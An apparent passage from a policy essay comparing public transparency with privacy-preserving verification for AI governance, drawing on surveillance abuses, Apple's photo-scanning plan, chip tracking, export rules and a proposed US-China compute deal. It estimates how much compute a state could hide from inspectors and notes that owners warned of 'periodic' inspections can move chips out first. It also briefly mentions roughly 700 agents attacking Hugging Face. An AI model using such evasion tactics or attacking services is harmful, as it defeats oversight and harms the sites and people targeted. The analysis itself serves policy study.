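| Abuse | How it came to light | How long that took |
|---|---|---|
| A search for a former girlfriend's emails | An audit of search records | Four days |
| A search for a girlfriend's calls | The employee's own admission | Seven years |
| The phone records programme | Snowden's leak | Seven years after the court first approved it |
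| The FBI's filtering tool | Justice Department officials found it | Unknown |
| The search for a woman who had had an abortion | Journalists read the search logs | Weeks |
| Individual Stasi informers | The government fell and the files became public | Up to four decades |

On this evidence, Brin is right that people can watch the watchers, but whether they succeed depends on what the watchers have done. An agency will often catch an employee who breaks its rules, because the employee embarrasses it. It has much less reason to expose a programme that its own leaders approved. To uncover such a programme, outsiders need a leak, a court case or access to the logs. People under the Stasi had none of these until the regime collapsed.

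Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, find a similar pattern in more recent systems. They report that some members of parliament learned of secret risk scoring, such as a Dutch model for detecting welfare fraud, only after leaks, and that oversight bodies in Britain could not inspect the raw data from bulk interception. These are brief examples, not a systematic count. Any list of abuses also leaves out those that nobody has discovered, which makes the means of discovery look more effective than they are.

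### A private check with a new target

People who prefer privacy technology may answer that these abuses were possible because agencies held the raw data. A system that reveals only selected answers would have given the NSA employees no calls to listen to. But a plan to scan phones for illegal images still raised the problem of misuse, even though it was designed to protect privacy.

In August 2021 Apple announced that American users' iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with an encrypted list of fingerprints supplied by child protection organisations. Apple could learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report the user if the photos were illegal. Apple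 would never see anyone's other photos.

The plan was thus a fairly pure example of structured transparency, since it would answer one narrow question and reveal almost nothing else. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security experts, argued that it would still create a tool for mass surveillance. The software compares fingerprints regardless of what they represent. If a government made Apple add the fingerprint of a protest poster or a leaked document, the same software would find everyone who had a copy, and users could not tell that anything had changed.

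To limit abuse, Apple said it would list only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations under different governments. It would also publish a fingerprint of the whole list, so that users could check that everyone had the same one. This would prevent a special list for one dissident, but it would not reveal what was on the shared list. Apple also promised to refuse any government that asked it to search for other material, but that promise would hold only until a country passed a law requiring Apple to comply.

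Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. By then the European Commission had proposed a law that could require messaging services to detect such images, including in encrypted chats. Barez and colleagues note that hundreds of academics and technical experts have criticised scanning on users' devices as incompatible with privacy and the presumption of innocence. In November 2025 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning but let companies keep scanning voluntarily.

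The objection applies equally to checks on AI. A program in a secure enclave that checks whether a chatbot user is planning a biological attack could be changed to check whether the user is planning a labor strike, and it would reveal just as little about everyone else. Attestation would expose the change, an improvement on Apple's unreadable list. But it helps only if the people being checked, or someone who represents them, can read the program and refuse the change.

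Apple's critics were describing a hypothetical abuse, and Apple never put the system into use. The plate readers are better evidence that police turn existing systems to new purposes. Together, the two cases suggest that privacy technology is much better at stopping operators from browsing the data than at stopping them from changing what the system looks for.

### Surveillance without the staff

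The Stasi needed about one full-time employee for every 180 East Germans. AI removes much of that labor cost. Anthropic's Clio processed 100,000 conversations for $48.81. A person reading one conversation a minute at $20 an hour would take 1,667 hours and cost about $33,000, nearly 700 times as much. This is only a rough guide to the cost of mass surveillance, because a secret police force would need better accuracy about individuals.

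Governments already use AI to monitor people. Barez and colleagues describe China's Sharp Eyes programme, which connects more than 200 million cameras, and a platform in Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and police checkpoints to flag people as risky before they have done anything. They argue that AI strengthens authoritarian governments, not that it caused their recent spread. They also argue that democracies use some of the same tools.

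Automated surveillance is dangerous partly because it involves fewer people who could resist or expose abuse. A human analyst can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and Snowden was able to leak files because he had access to them as a contractor. If software does the reading and a dozen officials receive the results, far fewer people know enough to leak anything. Phone companies and internet providers can sometimes limit abuse too, by challenging an order in court. Barez and colleagues report that India's Central Monitoring System lets the government tap communications without going through the providers, so citizens cannot know when it has done so.

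AI could also make audits cheaper. Software could compare several years of an agency's search records and flag an employee who keeps looking up the same woman. That would help most with misuse by individual staff, which audits already catch fairly well. It would do little about a programme that the agency's leaders want, unless an outsider runs the audit and receives every record.

### When verification becomes coercion

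Checking AI chips can be more threatening than it seems. It doesn't expose people's private lives, but someone who controls a country's chips has power over that country even if they never see its data. Baker and colleagues warn that some verification tools are also enforcement tools. For example, hardware that locks when its owner breaks a rule both proves compliance and forces it. A register of data centres also shows a rival where those centres are.

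Suppose a country runs its hospitals, banks and tax office on 50,000 imported chips, which stop working unless the exporter renews the chips' permission to run every month. The exporter could threaten to withhold permission during a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Zero-knowledge proofs and zero data retention would not prevent this, because they protect information and the exporter isn't trying to learn anything.

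Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. If either of two countries can halt the chips alone, each can blackmail the other, but if both have to agree, a country that breaks the rules can veto its own punishment. If five countries each hold part of a key and any three can act together, a country that wants to coerce another needs two allies, and a violator with only one ally cannot stop the other three. The arrangement fails if three of the five are close allies, so choosing the keyholders would be the hardest part of the negotiation.

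They also propose technology that protects confidential data, a restriction to very large uses of compute, and thorough vetting of the monitoring devices, with limits on what those devices can do. The historical cases give some idea of how much each guardrail would help:

| Guardrail | What it could have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the verifier only the agreed answers | NSA employees listening to their partners' calls | The phone records programme, whose collection a court had approved |
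| Covering only thousands of chips used for months | Nearly every case here, since all involved watching individuals | A later decision to cover smaller users |
| Vetting the devices and limiting what they can do | The FBI's filtering tool, if outsiders had inspected the software | The Texas search, which used the cameras as designed |
| Requiring several parties to approve | One country shutting down another's chips; the Texas search too, if the rule also covered searches | Parties that agree to abuse the system together |

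None of these safeguards would have restrained the Stasi, because nobody outside the East German government could have insisted on them. An international agreement is more promising in this respect, since a rival state has its own reasons to insist on safeguards. But as the critics of AI 2040 pointed out, the rival state has little reason to protect the other country's citizens.

Restricting monitoring to large uses of compute looks like the most valuable guardrail, because it would exclude personal computers and small companies. But governments could later change that rule. Section 215 covered only records relevant to an investigation, and officials later interpreted that to mean nearly all records. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that security features in chips and network taps might be able to check even small uses of a leading model. A treaty could make the limit harder to remove by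 allowing this equipment only in clusters of thousands of chips. A government that wanted to monitor smaller users would then have to install new devices in their buildings, which they would probably notice.

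## Can either strategy work worldwide?

Monitoring only clusters of thousands of chips would protect small users' privacy but leave everything they do unmonitored. The risk this creates depends on what people can do with a few chips, and they can do much more by running a finished model than by trying to train one.

A few very large sites train the leading models, many more data centres run agents for customers, and private owners run downloaded models on their own machines. Inspectors could visit every declared training site, and most of the data centres if enough countries let them in, but nobody has a list of the machines running downloaded models.

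### Large training sites

NVIDIA's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies can manufacture such chips, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China. Anyone who could audit all deliveries from their factories would know about nearly every new AI chip.

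The largest data centres are also getting harder to hide as they grow. In September 2024 the largest, Colossus 1, had the computing power of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. By June 2025 the largest had the equivalent of 300,000, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace has held, the largest site now has the equivalent of about 1.4 million. Data centres of this size can use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces.

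A public register could show where each site is, who owns it and how large its training runs are. Journalists and rival companies could compare the entries with satellite images. Privacy-preserving checks could let an inspector confirm that a training run stayed within a limit or followed agreed code, without revealing the code. Neither the register nor the checks would show much about chips that their owners never declared.

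Plan A is the deal between the US and China in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario. The group estimates with 80% confidence that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal without giving the US unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes that the US carries out its side of the plan competently. A reader quotes it in the discussion below the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* (2026).

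Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is just above 1.4%, the top of the group's 80% range, so it is better read as a cautious assumption than as the most likely outcome. But there is a 20% chance that the true figure is outside that range. If half of that chance is at the upper end, there is a one in ten chance that China could hide more than 1.4%.

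A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. The group's median estimate for the secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although one of the plan's authors notes that the estimate does not account for the chance that somebody detects the project. That is about as much as the largest site in the world would have today. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total ten times as large in January. The percentage is low only because the group expects the world to have far more chips by the time of a deal.

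The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is the main reason the group thinks the deal could tolerate some cheating. The calculation depends on the secret project improving its algorithms slowly, and the same reader asks what would stop it from rediscovering algorithms that the rest of the world had banned. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

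The estimate also covers only one year of preparation. A government that began hiding chips earlier would have hidden more of them, which is a reason to start recording chip sales long before anyone negotiates a treaty.

### Data centres that run agents

The number of data centres to inspect is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that this growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023.

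The capacity to run agents is growing faster still. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a November 2026 entry estimates that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier:

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8

An inspector who only counted chips would have missed that part of the growth. Similarly, a cap on the number of chips in a data centre would allow more agents every year.

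Responsibility is also harder to trace in this layer, because the company using the chips often doesn't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. A public register of owners would therefore not show who was running agents on the chips. Governments could learn that from the cloud companies, and requiring a handful of them to identify their customers would cover much of the industry.

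With full public transparency, outsiders could see the tenants, the agents' IDs and perhaps their logs, but this would also expose customers who had done nothing wrong. Privacy-preserving checks could confirm that the chips ran only approved models and that software had screened the requests. Either approach could miss a few harmful agents among billions of ordinary requests.

Gaps in coverage matter more for monitoring agents than for monitoring training. Suppose that in January 2026 a country with 0.1% of the world's AI computing power had refused all monitoring. It would have had about 15,000 H100-equivalents, too few to compete with the largest training sites. But if each could run ten agents at once, a hypothetical figure, the country could have hosted 150,000 agents, far more than the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face. The agents could also have attacked websites in other countries.

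A worldwide limit on training could therefore work with 99% coverage, but a worldwide system for watching agents could miss a serious attack even with 99.9% coverage. Websites and other services will need defences against unregistered agents.

### Models on private hardware

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier. The gap may be different for other dangerous skills, such as helping people make biological weapons.

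Six months is a short time for governments to prepare. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, because it feared that people would use the model for hacking and terrorism. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government lifted the ban only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. That remedy would not work for an equally capable open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

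Training a leading model on private hardware is much less realistic. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, and hundreds of ordinary chips make a poor substitute because they have too little memory and take too long to exchange data. The largest successful decentralised training run used specialised AI chips in several places, yet it reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks a government like China's could just about link that many, but not secretly. The estimate comes from people who want to regulate only large data centres, and nobody has tested it. But a small group could train a leading model this way only if the estimate were far too high.

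The estimate might no longer hold if sales of phones and computers doubled, because it would become easier to assemble enough of them unnoticed. Alexander expects sales to reach that level around the mid-2030s on current trends. Plan A would then limit production through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, but it would not require people to have a licence to own a laptop.

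These figures are reassuring about training, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model needs just enough hardware to run it, and the most dangerous use may take only a few hours.

Public transparency could show what an open-weight model can do, since anyone can test it, but not who was running it or why. Privacy-preserving checks would show even less, because private owners have no inspectors' equipment and no reason to install it. To monitor private use of these models, a government would need something like Bostrom's freedom tags, which are wearable surveillance devices with a hypothetical cost of $140 per person per year.

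Monitoring the first two layers can still help with the third. If evaluators find that a closed model can break into a common type of server, software companies have perhaps six months to fix the weakness before anyone can run a similar model at home. Limited disclosure would work better than full publication, because the companies need to learn of the finding quickly without the details reaching people who might exploit it.

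### Why a fixed limit wears out

Any rule based on computing power has to set a limit, and the right limit keeps changing because more companies cross it as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Inspectors would have about twenty times as many models to check, and many of those would no longer be among the most capable.

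Better algorithms meanwhile let developers build equally capable models below the limit. If efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier example, a model that needs a full-scale training run today will eventually need only a thousandth of that, which is the size of the largest decentralised run so far. The time this takes is

log 1,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 6.3 years

In a little over six years, people could train the equivalent of today's leading model without any large data centre, even if decentralised runs never got bigger. The danger would depend on how much defences had improved by then. A regulator can't solve both problems by moving the limit, because raising it lets more of the dangerous models through and lowering it makes the number of inspections harder to manage.

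Alexander concludes that once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no deal between distrustful countries can work, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two. It would also let computing power grow while heavily restricting new algorithms, since a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips.

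The researcher Tom Davidson objects that a deal that mainly limits research would pile up "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, each country would have an enormous stock of chips that it could quickly use for the research the deal had prevented. The AI Futures Project takes the objection seriously and suggests that someone work out a version that mainly limits chips, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce. The limit on chips would have to fall over time to offset any algorithmic advances people still made.

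### What the US and China would have to reveal

Under Plan A, the US and China would each have to open their chip companies' customer records and admit the other's auditors. The US would mostly expose private companies' secrets, such as who rents chips from Amazon or Microsoft. China would have to reveal how many chips Huawei and SMIC really produce, and account for any it had smuggled in. Both would have to decide what to do about military computing.

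Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind in the race and a deal would give it a tie. By the same reasoning, the US has a motive to refuse. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming unusually wise American leaders. In the discussion below the group's post, one of the plan's authors admits that the plan depends on the US government changing course and "probably won't happen regardless of the timeline", but thinks support could grow as AI affects more people's lives.

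A deal would also have to last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. These agreements collapsed for political reasons, and better inspection equipment would probably not have saved them.

Either the US or China could block a worldwide limit on training by refusing to join. Alexander argues that other countries matter much less, because they either depend on one of the two or can't do much with AI. Plan A would still offer them data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander's argument is plausible for training, since a country that refuses can be denied new chips. It is much less convincing for agents, because a country that already has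 a few thousand chips can run agents on them even if it gets no more.

### What governments have agreed so far

The most detailed rules in force apply to exports. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department published Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it easier to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. The department had normally refused such sales. It now considers each one separately, provided the exporter meets several conditions:

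- The buyer must check its own customers' identities and keep out prohibited users, such as armed forces.
- The exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
- Cloud providers may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone missing from the licence, unless the department agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
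- The total computing power sold to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received in the same type of chip.

These conditions include some of what a verification system would need, particularly the list of remote users. They apply only to these sales, although Alexander presents them as requirements on AI chipmakers in general. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security, but the rule doesn't require the chips to report their location after delivery.

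Congress is considering location checks for chips in the Chip Security Act, which its supporters hope to attach to the annual defence bill. Exporters could comply through inspections, company statements, or a location signal from each chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to journalists' questions.

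The bill may turn out weaker than it sounds. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism of its choice. If the government chooses inspections, they need only be "periodic". Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips out of the building first. The objection is sound, since spot checks depend on surprise. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December 2026.

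In November, the Commerce Department released an interim rule to close a loophole in the chip controls, its first policy response to a scandal involving NVIDIA's former chief executive, Jensen Huang (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

All these American measures would give the US more information about chips in other countries without giving those countries any about chips in the US. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection to plans to add three chip control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. The technology for tracking chips could later support a mutual agreement, but China may be less willing to trust it after the US has used it to enforce export bans.

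International commitments are broader and much vaguer. On September 21, 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, though France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France then hosted its own meeting, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories, which are nine governments, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

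The signatories agree to develop common tests for the most capable models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. This last promise may be the most useful for detecting covert projects, because it needs no new technology.

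The declaration calls for urgent results on verification, but its commitments do not mention chips or inspections of data centres. On open-weight models, developers only acknowledge that people may remove the safeguards. The agreement sets no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The EU's duty to report serious incidents is stronger because it is law, but it applies only after an incident has happened.

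### Who pays and who must consent

The two strategies place their costs on different people, and the costs change from one layer to the next:

| Layer | Public transparency: who pays | Public transparency: who must consent | Private checks: who pays | Private checks: who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training sites | Developers, who lose trade secrets | Each government, for its own companies | Chip owners, who install the equipment | Both rival states, which must trust the equipment |
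| Data centres running agents | Customers, who lose privacy | Every country that hosts many agents | Cloud companies, and their customers through higher prices | The same countries, and whoever sets the questions |
| Private hardware | Everyone, in privacy and taxes | Nearly every country | Owners, if a workable check existed | Nearly every owner |

Cost is probably the smaller problem. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a 3% increase would set buyers back only about a month. His guess may be too low, but even a 10% increase would set them back only about three months.

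Both strategies need rival states' consent to work worldwide, and it is hard to get, but only private checks need it before they can start. A government can order its own companies to publish research without asking anyone abroad, but its rivals get the research even if they publish nothing. Private checks reveal less, so a country risks less by accepting them. However, rival states must agree on which equipment to use, which questions to ask and who may enter the buildings.

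The US has found a way around this by attaching conditions to chips that other countries want. Buyers of H200 chips must accept the identity checks, and the Trump administration allowed the sales in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra explained. This method could probably bring many smaller countries into a monitoring system. It gives the US much less power over China, which has its own chipmakers, and none over someone who has already downloaded a model and owns a computer that can run it.
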